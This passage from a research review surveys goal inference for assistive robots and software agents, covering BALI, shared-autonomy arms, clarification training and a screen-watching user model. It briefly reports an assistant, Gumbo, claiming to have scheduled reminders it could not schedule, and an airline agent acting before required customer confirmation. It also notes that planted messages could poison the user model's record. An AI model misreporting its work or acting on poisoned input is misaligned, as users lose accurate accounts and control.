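Ghose and colleagues found all the differences between BALI and the other methods statistically significant. But the 967 trials reuse the same 30 recipes about 32 times each, so they provide less evidence than 967 independent trials would. The gap in mistakes is too large for this to matter much, whereas 57.5% and 56.7% are practically equal.

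The robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per meal in the open-ended setting. With the small model, allowing questions reduced mistakes from 4.90 to 4.10, or about 0.4 per question. If answering a question is as much trouble as one wasted step, the questions caused more trouble than they prevented. The large model made 3.12 mistakes with questions, but part of that improvement may be due to the model rather than the questions.

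Questions look better when the robot is judged by how often it is right. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a household robot that decides whether to ask or act, and scores it by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. Applying this formula to how often BALI's top guess was correct gives about 0.70 with questions and the small model, compared with 0.58 without questions.

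### What counts as a correct guess

In the open-ended setting, the robot writes its guesses in its own words, so it might guess "yogurt with berries and oats" when the recipe is called "fruit parfait". Ghose and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether such a guess is correct, although the accuracy figures depend on that decision.

The rule matters because many recipes are nearly identical. The 2026 study used 30 recipes of the same six types, including six parfaits: plain, fruit, fruit and nut, fruit and chocolate, nut and chocolate, and one with all three. Nobody could tell some of these apart until the person reached for the nuts or the chocolate.

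Some of the reported results are also hard to reconcile. With questions in the open-ended setting, the robot reportedly made its last incorrect guess 6 to 7% of the way through the meal on average. Its top guess should then have been correct at least 93% of the time, but the reported figures are 75 and 79%. The results would be compatible if the timing measure counted any of the top three guesses, which included a correct one almost 99% of the time, but Ghose and colleagues don't say that it did.

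### What the list of recipes changed

Having the list reduced mistakes for every method in the table, by more than half in most cases, probably because the list ruled out sensible steps that weren't in the recipes. For example, a banana would go well in a fruit parfait, but no parfait in the 2026 list contains one, so a robot that fetched a banana would be making a mistake.

The list affected guesses differently. With questions, the share of correct top guesses fell from 75.2% to 64.0%, and the share with the right dish in the top three fell from 98.8% to 90.3%. A perfect reasoner could not do worse on average after learning that the answer was one of 30 recipes. The language model may have had trouble choosing among similar names, or free-text guesses may have been scored more leniently.

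Lenient scoring would also explain why questions added almost 18 percentage points in the open-ended setting but only 1.5 in the closed one. Asking "Warm or chilled?" distinguishes oatmeal from parfait, which might be enough for a loosely worded guess to count, but not a fruit parfait from a fruit and nut parfait. Accuracy is therefore hard to compare across the two settings. Mistakes are easier to compare because the researchers counted them against the same recipes.

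Questions can separate similar recipes if the robot knows exactly what goes into each one. In another version, the robot also learned from 10,000 sample sequences of steps for each recipe. Without questions, its top guess was correct 68.4% of the time and it made 0.12 mistakes per meal. When it asked an average of 1.23 questions, its top guess was correct 95.0% of the time and it made no mistakes. This is close to a best case, since the robot knew in detail how to make every recipe the simulated person might choose.

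Because it had no list, BALI took about three extra steps per meal in trials without questions and 2.5 in trials with them. The trials don't measure the benefit of working without a list, because every simulated person wanted one of the 30 recipes. To measure it, the researchers would have to include people who wanted something else, such as pancakes, and test how well a robot with the list performed.

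### Whether the comparison with GOOD is fair

Ma and colleagues designed the original GOOD, the version tested here, for conversations in which the assistant asks a question every round. In the kitchen, most of the evidence came from the person's actions, which GOOD could not use. GOOD also moved towards the single most probable dish without looking ahead. Ghose and colleagues report how many questions BALI asked, but not how many GOOD asked.

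The comparison is reasonable evidence that dialogue alone is a poor basis for helping someone who mostly acts rather than talks. It doesn't show how much of BALI's lead over GOOD came from watching the person and how much from better planning, because the methods differ in both. A fairer test would add descriptions of the person's actions, such as "the person fetched oats", to GOOD's transcript, give both methods the same planner, and allow them the same number of questions.

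### Three meals with a real robot

The researchers also tried BALI on a robot arm with three members of their research group who had not worked on the project. Coloured beads stood in for liquids, and the appliances had no heat or blades. The system did not recognize actions by camera, so participants told the robot about each action aloud.

One participant asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie. The robot guessed that the dish contained fruit but began blending before the participant had fetched all the ingredients. Another asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that would have suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. They chose the bowl, and the robot helped make a salad. The only step this participant marked as a mistake was the robot pouring in oil. Every salad in the 2026 list contains oil, so a robot following that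 list could have made the same mistake.

The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step, even with the small model and a look-ahead of only two steps. For a task with a dozen steps, that adds up to about two and a half minutes of waiting. To reduce the delay, Ghose and colleagues suggest considering fewer actions, storing relevance scores for reuse, or using smaller models.

They also tested BALI only with people who wanted the same dish throughout. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that can handle a change of dish, but only between recipes on a fixed list. The robot tracks combinations of past steps that could belong to the same recipe. If none of them fits any recipe, it infers that the person has changed their mind. In a demonstration, one of the researchers started a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender.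 The robot recognized the change and helped make a fruit parfait.

That test would be less reliable without a list. A language model can usually propose some dish that explains an odd combination of steps, so the robot might miss a real change of goal. If none of the proposed dishes fits, the person may have changed their mind, or they may always have wanted something that was never proposed.

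## A teleoperated arm that keeps revising its guesses

BALI's robot takes turns with the cook, so a wrong guess wastes a step. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, a wrong guess can pull the arm away from where they want it. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, by Fu, Xu and colleagues, describes an arm that guesses the operator's task, adds a little help and replaces its guesses as the work goes on. The operator might open an oven, pick up a sponge and then clean a plate, without giving the robot a list of these tasks beforehand.

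### Sharing control of one arm

Steering a jointed arm with a joystick is slow, because even opening a cabinet takes many small corrections. Under shared autonomy, the robot combines the person's commands with its own. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to space robots of the early 1970s, which were too far away to control directly and too unreliable to work alone. Assistive robotics, which includes arms for people with limited movement, was the most common application in the 195 recent papers it reviewed.

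Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, described many earlier methods with one formula:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

Here α is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. To choose its own command, the robot first uses inverse planning to predict which of the objects in the scene the person is reaching for. Both the robot and the person know these possible goals when the task begins. Dragan and Srinivasa tested eight people and found that strong help was better for hard tasks, but people disagreed about strong help for easier ones.

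### When the task is missing from the list

*SARI* (2022) gives the example of someone steering a wheelchair-mounted arm towards a fridge door. If opening the fridge isn't on the arm's list of tasks, the arm treats the movement as a mistake and steers towards a task that is on the list.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, showed that a robot can become certain of the wrong goal. They moved a simulated arm along the best path to a goal the robot didn't know, and the robot's belief in one of its two known goals quickly rose to 1. If the robot's share of control had depended on that belief, the person would have had no control left.

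Their robot instead uses β, which falls when no known goal explains the person's movements. The person's share of control is 1/β, or 1 if β is below 1, so they keep a quarter at β = 4 and all of it at β = 0.5. If β is low for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns the new goal from them and adds it to the list.

That list can grow, but only after the person has done the new task without help. Fu and colleagues use a language model to propose tasks that nobody has demonstrated yet. They describe their system as a particle filter, like the Block Words program, with one step that proposes goals and another that reweights them. A system with a fixed list is a special case that proposes goals once, at the start, and only reweights them after that. Their system proposes goals repeatedly, so putting food in the oven can become a candidate once the person has opened the door.

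### Proposing goals until few new ones appear

Cameras locate the objects on the table, and a program describes the scene in sentences. A language model receives this description and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. It proposes new goals, each written as an action followed by an object, such as Open(Oven).

Duplicates are easier to find in this format than among free sentences. The system groups two proposals if they mean the same action and the same object, even if the wording differs. But the format has no place for a condition such as "slowly" or "without moving the cups".

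The program requests many proposals in parallel and then goes through them one at a time. To decide when it has enough, it uses the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers:

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of proposals so far, and f₁ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. Coverage estimates the probability that the next proposal will repeat an earlier one. To see why, imagine that one of the n proposals, picked at random, came last. It would have been new only if no other proposal matched it, which is true of f₁ of them.

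If two of ten proposals are goals that came up only once, coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80, and the program continues. If only one of twenty proposals is such a goal, coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, the level Fu and colleagues require. The program then drops goals that came up only once and weights the others by how often they came up. Suppose the twenty proposals were Open(Oven) ten times, PickUp(Sponge) six times, Clean(Plate) three times and Push(Microwave) once. The program drops Push(Microwave) and gives Open(Oven) a starting weight of 10/19, or about 0.53.

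The Block Words program corrects for how readily it proposes each word, whereas this system treats a goal as probable if the language model proposes it often. That is reasonable if the model proposes goals about as often as people have them.

The estimate is rough for such small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general bound on its error. With 20 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is more than 1, which is useless for a probability. Reducing it to 0.05 takes over 10,000 samples. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

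Checking after every proposal can also end the search too early. If the first two proposals match, no goal has come up exactly once, so coverage is 1 and the search stops with only one goal on the list. If there are three possible goals and the model proposes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this would happen 38% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of proposals would prevent it, but Fu and colleagues don't mention one.

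Even a perfect estimate would only measure how well the candidate goals cover what the language model would propose, not what the person might want. Fu and colleagues mention putting the sponge in the microwave as a valid but unlikely goal. If the model proposes it once in a thousand tries, coverage can easily reach 0.95 without it. The goal of a person who does want to microwave the sponge is then missing from the candidates, as it was for the builder spelling "chump".

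### Inferring the goal from the joystick

For each candidate goal, the system works out how the arm would move to achieve it and compares that movement with the person's. Their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The likelihood is

P(joystick input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (alignment + 1))

Suppose β is 2, and Open(Oven) and PickUp(Sponge) each have a weight of 0.5. The person pushes the joystick in a direction with an alignment of 0.9 with the first goal and 0.1 with the second. The likelihood ratio is exp(3.8) to exp(2.2), or about 44.7 to 9.0, so the weights become 0.83 and 0.17. The robot starts helping when a weight passes 0.8, so one update is enough in this example.

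Each weight is capped at 0.95. Without this cap, ten such updates in a row would make the odds in favour of the oven nearly nine million to one, and the person would need about as many opposite updates to reverse them. With the cap, the odds are at most 19 to 1. If the person then turns towards the sponge and the alignments swap, the oven's weight falls to 0.79 after one update and the robot stops helping with it. After three updates, the sponge's weight is 0.86.

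The program smooths the joystick input by averaging it over one second, so updates less than a second apart may partly count the same movement twice. The cap also limits the overconfidence this can cause.

When the robot does help, its share of control is 0.1. If the person steers forward at 10 cm per second and the robot commands 10 cm per second to the left, the arm moves forward at 9 cm per second and left at 1, about 6 degrees off the person's course. The person can therefore always override the robot, and only the person opens and closes the gripper. If they let go of the joystick, the arm still moves, according to the formula, at a tenth of the speed the robot commands.

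### Handing back control when no goal fits

The person gets full control if their movement has an alignment below 0 with every candidate goal, which means that either the right goal is missing or the robot is trying to achieve it in the wrong way. The language model receives this information before its next proposals.

This rule catches only clear mismatches. Suppose the alignments are 0.3 and −0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The difference is still 0.8, so the weights are again 0.83 and 0.17, and the robot starts helping with a goal 73 degrees away from the person's direction. As with the robot that lacked a feature for the person's body, Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other.

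More candidates make the rule less useful. If three objects are evenly spaced around the gripper, every direction across the table is within 60 degrees of one of them. As long as the robot's movements lead straight to the objects, the rule will never apply, whatever the person is trying to do. The β in Zurek and colleagues' method is a stricter test because it measures how well a goal explains the whole path so far. In Fu and colleagues' system, the robot's small share of control is probably a more important protection than the rule, since a wrong guess that the rule misses can only nudge the arm.

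### Turning a goal into motion

A goal such as Open(Oven) does not specify how the robot should move, so the system keeps a library of skills, which are short programs labelled in the same way as the goals. A language model writes each skill from simpler functions, such as one that moves the gripper to a given position. The skill for Open(Oven) lines the gripper up with the door and pulls it open. When the robot uses the skill, it fills in the current positions of the gripper and oven and the current angle of the door.

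Generated code often fails in practice, so the system learns from the person's steering. When the person completes a goal, the system records the arm's path and reduces it to a few waypoints. If the library has no skill for that goal, the language model writes one using the waypoints as an example. If a skill already exists, the model revises it using the old code and the new path. Writing code takes too long while the person is steering, so the robot uses the version already in the library.

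Until the robot has a skill for a goal, it may assume a straight line towards the object, which makes goals that involve the same object harder to tell apart. Without skills, Open(Oven) and Clean(Oven) produce the same line, so they have the same alignment whatever the person does. If they start with equal weights, neither can pass 0.8.

Fu and colleagues store each correction under a particular goal. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) presents a method for using corrections across tasks. The method collects people's verbal corrections with code that worked, groups related entries, and gives them to the language model when it needs a new skill. On unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded more often than methods that used only the relevant human feedback.

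### CASPER and SAPS

Fu and colleagues compared their arm with two other recent systems, which differ from it in how they obtain the goal and how much control they take:

| | New method | CASPER | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Several weighted guesses | One guess, which the person confirms | The person's instruction |
| Robot's control while helping | 0.1 | Full | Depends on the version |
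| Source of movements | Code revised after corrections | Eight prepared skills | A pretrained robot model |

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to list the tasks the person could plausibly do next as options in a multiple-choice question. The system then prompts the model several times in parallel to choose the option that best fits the recent camera images. If enough of the choices agree, the robot suggests that task aloud. The person presses a key to accept or reject it, and if they accept, the robot carries out the whole task.

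Common sense helps identify the intended target. If someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the pot is more likely to be the target even if the laptop is closer. Waiting for agreement also reduced wrong suggestions. But agreement has the same limitation as coverage, because repeated calls to one model can return the same wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' study of 13 people, the success rate was 88.9% with CASPER and 76.4% with direct control.

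*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends a person's joystick commands with movements that a pretrained model generates from a written instruction and camera images. It does not infer a goal. While the person uses the joystick, one version splits control equally between the person and the model, another gives the person full control, and a third adjusts the shares according to how well the two commands align. In all three, the model takes over completely when the person lets go. With a real arm, SAPS had a success rate between 64.3% and 77.4%, compared with 34.5% for direct control and 8.3% for the model alone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that SAPS can fail when the model is confidently wrong.

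### Results with twelve people

Fu and colleagues recruited 12 people from a campus community, and half of them had experience with robots. This sample size is typical for the field, where Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 participants. Each person sat beside the table and used direct control, SAPS, CASPER and the new method to do tasks in three scenes. A trial was successful if the person finished within 90 seconds. Printed markers identified the objects, so the results don't include errors in recognising them.

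For the first two scenes, CASPER and the new method started with the same library of relevant skills, and SAPS had trained on ten demonstrations of each task. The new method succeeded more often and took less total time than either of the others. It also inferred the goal more accurately than CASPER, whose wrong suggestions people had to keep overriding.

The third scene contained new tasks. SAPS received no extra training for them, and the other two methods had no relevant skills. The new method reached a 100% success rate after three runs, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But people repeated the tasks three times only with the new method. They steered the robot through each task themselves in the first run, so some of the later improvement may have come from their own practice.

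Direct control is the more informative comparison. The new method reduced people's effort, since they spent less time operating the joystick, but success and total time were similar. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new method, and the other preferred direct control. Eight ranked SAPS last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs".

The study doesn't show how much of this benefit came from revising the list of goals. CASPER also proposes new candidates as the scene changes, and the two methods differ in how many guesses they keep, how much control they take and whether they learn from corrections. Isolating the effect of revision would require testing the same arm with its first set of goals fixed.

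CASPER and SAPS had both beaten direct control in their developers' studies, and differences in the set-up may explain some of the change. Liu and colleagues ran CASPER on GPT-4o, which can process images. Fu and colleagues ran both CASPER and their own method on GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model, so their version of CASPER probably relied on written descriptions of the scene. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants watched the real arm through a webcam, which made direct control harder, so help could make more of a difference. That would fit Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people value strong help mainly when a task is hard.

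Users don't always prefer the faster option, either. Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. With the real arm, SAPS reduced his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate, but he found using it more work than direct control, which he ranked first. Fu and colleagues' light assistance might suit such a user better, but they don't report testing it with anyone who depends on an assistive arm.

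The operator can also name the goal. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator describes the target in words, and the robot finds it in the camera image and gently corrects the steering towards it. The robot then doesn't have to guess, but the operator has to give a new instruction for each target. Dragan and Srinivasa argued that inferring the goal from movement is often faster and lets people change their minds easily. Knowing the goal is also not enough for good help. In Fu and colleagues' study, SAPS users stated their goals aloud but succeeded less often in the prepared scenes than people using the new method, which had to guess.

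## Software assistants whose users leave part of the goal unsaid

People rarely state their whole goal when they type a request to a software assistant. Someone who types "Order the ingredients for a vanilla cake" hasn't mentioned dairy, the number of guests or the budget. The assistant can guess the rest, ask about it, or infer it from what it has already seen the person do.

### Guessing the missing goals

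Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested how well language models guess the goals a person leaves unstated. They used five standard planning problems: stacking blocks with a robot hand (Blocksworld), serving sandwiches to children, delivering packages by truck, exploring a planet with rovers, and pointing satellites. Each goal was a short statement, such as "block 5 is on block 1". The simulated person had two to six goals, and the instructions given to the robot usually contained about half of them.

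The language model also received the plan that the person expected the robot to follow. This plan never worked in reality, because a program had given the person two to four false beliefs about the starting situation. Similarly, a shopper might leave eggs off the list because they wrongly believe there are some in the fridge.

The plan was still strong evidence of the missing goals, because it achieved every goal in the world as the person imagined it. The missing goals were therefore always among the statements that would be true at the end, and the model had to separate them from side effects, such as a block ending up with nothing on top. The possible goals came from a fixed set of statements, and an average Blocksworld problem had only 60.

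In the first experiment, the models had to name all the person's goals straight away. In the second, they named the goals after writing questions that a DeepSeek model answered in the role of the person. The table compares the two experiments using the same basic prompt. A fully correct answer names every goal and adds no extra ones.

| Model | Domain | All goals named, without → with answers | Hidden goals named | Fully correct answers |
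|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Blocksworld | 65% → 83% | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Childsnack | 71% → 75% | 49% → 55% | 20% → 18% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Driverlog | 63% → 71% | 37% → 52% | 31% → 32% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Rovers | 62% → 76% | 48% → 60% | 22% → 21% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Satellite | 47% → 59% | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Blocksworld | 72% → 74% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% |
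| Qwen3.5-27B | Childsnack | 74% → 72% | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Driverlog | 82% → 79% | 66% → 57% | 39% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Rovers | 88% → 84% | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Satellite | 74% → 72% | 55% → 51% | 12% → 11% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Blocksworld | 63% → 70% | 33% → 46% | 3% → 7% |

The score for hidden goals is more informative than the score for all goals. For example, if the person has four goals and the robot already knows two, a model that only repeats the known goals gets 50% for all goals and 0% for hidden ones.

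Answers to its questions helped Gemma find more hidden goals in every domain and doubled its score in Blocksworld. With answers, Qwen found fewer hidden goals in four of the five domains. Both models also added wrong goals much more often after reading the answers. The share of responses with at least one extra goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. In Rovers, Qwen's share rose from 5% to 34%, which probably explains much of the drop in its fully correct responses.

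The experiment's design may have put Qwen at a disadvantage. Qwen asked four questions on average and Gemma two, but fewer than a fifth of Qwen's questions were directly about the goals. Most were about the plan, such as why it included a step that served no known goal. The simulated person had no sound basis for answering these, because its prompt contained the goals and the questions but not the plan. Sikes and Sreedharan also found that the simulated person sometimes made false statements, such as saying that the robot's list of goals was complete.

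In other cases the simulated person was too helpful and listed every goal. The model then only had to copy them, so Gemma's gains don't show that it asked good questions.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. One version said that achieving all the goals was the top priority and that the person might have others in mind. The other said that the robot's goals were an incomplete subset and that some goals might be unachievable. Without answers, Qwen reached 66% of the hidden goals in Driverlog with the first version and 48% with the second. With answers, scores were about the same for both versions.

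No model asked a question in the first experiment. This is weak evidence about how they would behave with a real user, because the prompt told them to give a final answer and nobody was there to reply. A fourth model, Llama, ran out of time or space on most problems, and so did Mistral on problems outside Blocksworld. All four are fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

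An assistant needs some way to tell a useful question from a useless one. BALI, the kitchen robot, chose questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty over its list of dishes. A customer-service assistant has no such list. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, get around this by training on conversations where the true goal is known. They score a question by how much the answer raises the probability that a language model gives to a written description of that goal:

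reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The average is over the words, or parts of words, in the description, so a long goal doesn't score differently just because it is long. In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10 and pay any difference with a gift card, but has not yet mentioned the card.

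| Assistant's choice | Average log-probability of the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | −3.26 | 0 |
| Ask the customer to confirm the gray leather sneakers | −3.32 | −0.05 |
| Ask how the customer wants to pay | −2.62 | 0.65 |

The payment question raises the typical probability of each word in the description from about 3.8% to 7.3%. The confirmation question makes the true goal slightly less probable, because the exchange adds text but no information. This small penalty trains the model not to ask a question when it has no useful one.

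By Bayes' rule, this reward measures how much more probable the customer's answer is given their true goal than on average over all goals. A particular gift card number, which few customers would give, therefore earns the question a higher reward than "Yes, that's right," which almost anyone could say. The method needs the true goal only during training. Afterwards, the model asks the kinds of questions that earned high rewards in similar conversations.

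Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a "clarifier" that works alongside a separate agent. They used τ-bench, a test in which agents look up orders, change bookings and follow company rules while serving simulated customers. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier may ask the customer one question. In training, it generates several candidate questions for the same point in the conversation, a simulated customer answers each, and the training program makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

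Deng and colleagues' first attempts failed because the simulated customer was too cooperative. The clarifier learned to keep asking whether the customer wanted to add anything else, and each time the customer revealed the next part of the goal. They then switched to a stricter customer, who answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when the question is specific. Sikes and Sreedharan's study had no such safeguard against generic questions.

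With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the average success rate was 15.4% without a clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. Training also cut the number of questions per task from 4.2 to 1.3. Clarifiers trained on two other signals did worse than no clarifier. One signal was a language model's judgment of each question's quality, and the other was the final probability of the goal, without subtracting the starting probability.

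Deng and colleagues report that their clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, while adding 1.2 questions and 0.3 steps per task. The individual results average 27.0%, so the gain is closer to 3.4 percentage points. Success rose by 1.4 points on the 115 shop tasks and 5.4 on the 50 airline tasks, although the clarifier was trained only on shop tasks. That amounts to fewer than two extra successes per agent on the shop tasks and fewer than three on the airline tasks. All five agents improved, which makes it less likely that the gain was luck.

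Missing information was not the main reason these agents failed. When the customer gave Qwen3-8B the complete request at the start, it still succeeded in only 18% of tasks. Leaving details out lowered the success rate only slightly, and the clarifier recovered most of that loss. The two stronger agents, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, gained the most from the clarifier (4.3 and 6.4 points), probably because they could make better use of the answers.

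In another test, the researchers varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask. Average success rose from about 15% to more than 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher ones. The researchers suggest that long exchanges distract the agent.

This clarifier asks questions only after the agent has acted, so even a good question can also come too late. One airline customer asked for a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" without saying whether that was the limit for the upgrade or for the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the budget. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the rule requiring the customer's confirmation.

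### Deciding whether the request is complete

An agent could avoid this mistake by judging the request before acting. Many agents already report their confidence at each step, but low confidence can have two causes. The shop may have hundreds of similar shirts, in which case the agent should search carefully, or the customer may not have mentioned a size, in which case it should ask.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent rate how incomplete the request is before it chooses an action, then separately rate its confidence in that action as usual. For the first rating, 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models that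 don't provide access to their internal probabilities.

The agent can also give a high rating without generating any candidate goals. BALI's robot never asked a question when it had proposed only one dish, but an agent using Matsnev's method could still detect that the person hadn't said what they wanted to eat.

Matsnev tested the method on a simulated web shop and simulated household tasks, after making half the requests incomplete. A program removed details such as color from the shopping requests and turned household requests into ones like "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original. The agents therefore had to recognize when to ask but didn't have to write a question.

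The measure is F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. A perfect agent scores 1.

| Model | Shopping, one rating | Shopping, separate ratings | Household, one rating | Household, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
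| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Separate ratings helped in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a lot. But an agent that asked about every request would get an F1 score of 0.67 on both tests, because half its questions would be justified and it would miss no incomplete request. On average, the method did worse than that at shopping and about the same in the household tasks, which shows how poorly these models recognized incomplete requests. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. Asking every time isn't necessarily a better policy, though, because it would annoy users and F1 hardly penalizes that.

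The extra ratings may also have made the agents worse at their tasks. Average success across five models and five tests fell from 28.6% with one rating to 27.0% with separate ratings. This drop could be chance, but GPT-5.1's success on realistic website tasks fell much further, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that some agents wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then reasoned only briefly about the action. Matsnev concludes that models should learn this skill in training, as Deng and colleagues' clarifier did, rather than from a longer prompt.

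### Learning from the screen

An assistant could avoid many questions if it already knew the person. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches a person's screen and writes sentences about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears, the program might write that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (1.0) and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). Only the second is a goal, but sentences about facts and habits help the program guess other goals.

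The program, called a General User Model, works in three main steps:

1. Propose: One model turns screenshots into a written description of what the person did. A language model explains what this might reveal about the person, writes new sentences, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly each sentence will go out of date.
2. Retrieve: A search finds older sentences on the same subject, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates. A language model then labels each as identical, similar or unrelated to the new sentence.
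3. Revise: The language model rewrites related sentences in light of the new evidence and gives them a new confidence.

In an example from the first author's computer, the program recorded, with a confidence of 6, that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then recorded, also with a confidence of 6, that he sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Its revised statement, with a confidence of 10, was that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him.

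This resembles the other systems that propose and reweight guesses, but the language model chooses the two sixes and the ten itself, with no formula relating them. As in GOOD, the confidences don't have to add up to one. A sentence whose confidence falls to zero stays in the record, but searches no longer return it by default.

To check the sentences, 18 people each ran the program on 200 of their own emails and judged a sample of the results. They rated 76% of the sentences as correct, including every one with a confidence of 10. Versions without the retrieval step, or without both retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full program's sentences in direct comparisons. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve because a sentence can be correct but obvious, such as one stating that the user knew investments could lose money.

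The researchers measured calibration, or how well the confidences matched the outcomes, with the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, where a correct sentence counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The full program scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the version without retrieval.

A program that gave every sentence a confidence of 0.76 would have had a Brier score of 0.18, so the full program's confidences were only slightly more useful than a constant. In a second study, the program monitored five people's screens for five days. Accuracy was 79% and the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by rating everything at 0.5. Most of the error came from giving correct sentences too little confidence. An assistant that relied on these confidences would miss chances to help more often than it would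 act on something false.

### Deciding when to interrupt

In the second study, an assistant called Gumbo used the sentences to offer help that nobody had requested. It shows a suggestion if the expected benefit of interrupting is higher than that of staying silent. Rearranging Shaikh and colleagues' formulas gives a simple rule:

show the suggestion if P > F ÷ (B + F + M)

To decide whether to show a suggestion, Gumbo uses a language model to estimate four numbers. P is the probability that the person would find the suggestion useful, B is the benefit if they do, F is the harm of a useless interruption, and M is the harm of failing to offer something useful. If B is 6, F is 3 and M is 1, Gumbo shows any suggestion with a probability above 0.3. Too many suggestions still passed this test because it doesn't account for how many others the person has just seen, so Gumbo also has a limit of one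 suggestion per minute.

Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent. For one person who was about to move across the country, Gumbo planned the move using the date, the budget and conversations with a roommate. Another enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for a honeymoon and left the rest to him. The Minecraft assistant's goals could not represent a person's wish to do some of the planning himself.

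Other suggestions came after the person had already done the task. In about a fifth of cases, Gumbo had the right idea but failed to carry it out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no way to schedule them.

### Privacy and planted evidence

A program that records everything on the screen will also record things the person wants to keep private. Before storing anything, the General User Model checks whether the person would expect it to have that information. It does this by comparing the new material with what the person has shared before. If the person has never shared bank passwords, for example, it blocks them.

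The email participants reviewed 180 sentences that had passed this check and objected to 7 of them. At that rate, a person would object to about 39 sentences in a record of 1,000. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Those friends could not edit or delete the sentences, since only the user controls the record.

The check can also produce wrong inferences from ordinary behaviour. One participant in the screen study had discussed a sensitive subject with other people, and the program inferred that it could store the information too. The participant thought the program should follow stricter standards than their behaviour implied.

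In another case, the program read a phishing email and inferred that the participant was interested in its subject. Three of the seven privacy violations came from this participant. The email was not aimed at the program, but Shaikh and colleagues warn that an advertiser or attacker could write messages to change what it records about a user. Any assistant that relied on that record would then pursue a goal the attacker had chosen.

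The researchers want people to run the program on their own computers. In the studies, however, the language models ran on the research team's servers. All five participants in the screen study knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew. One said that without the trust this connection gave them, "I would never install this thing." Two others sometimes forgot the program was running.

### What developers tell their models

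AI companies also publish guidance on how their models should understand users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its model Claude, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals. An immediate desire is the outcome they want from a conversation, and a final goal is the deeper aim behind it. The cake shopper's immediate desire might be a full cart, and their final goal might be a party where every guest can eat the cake.

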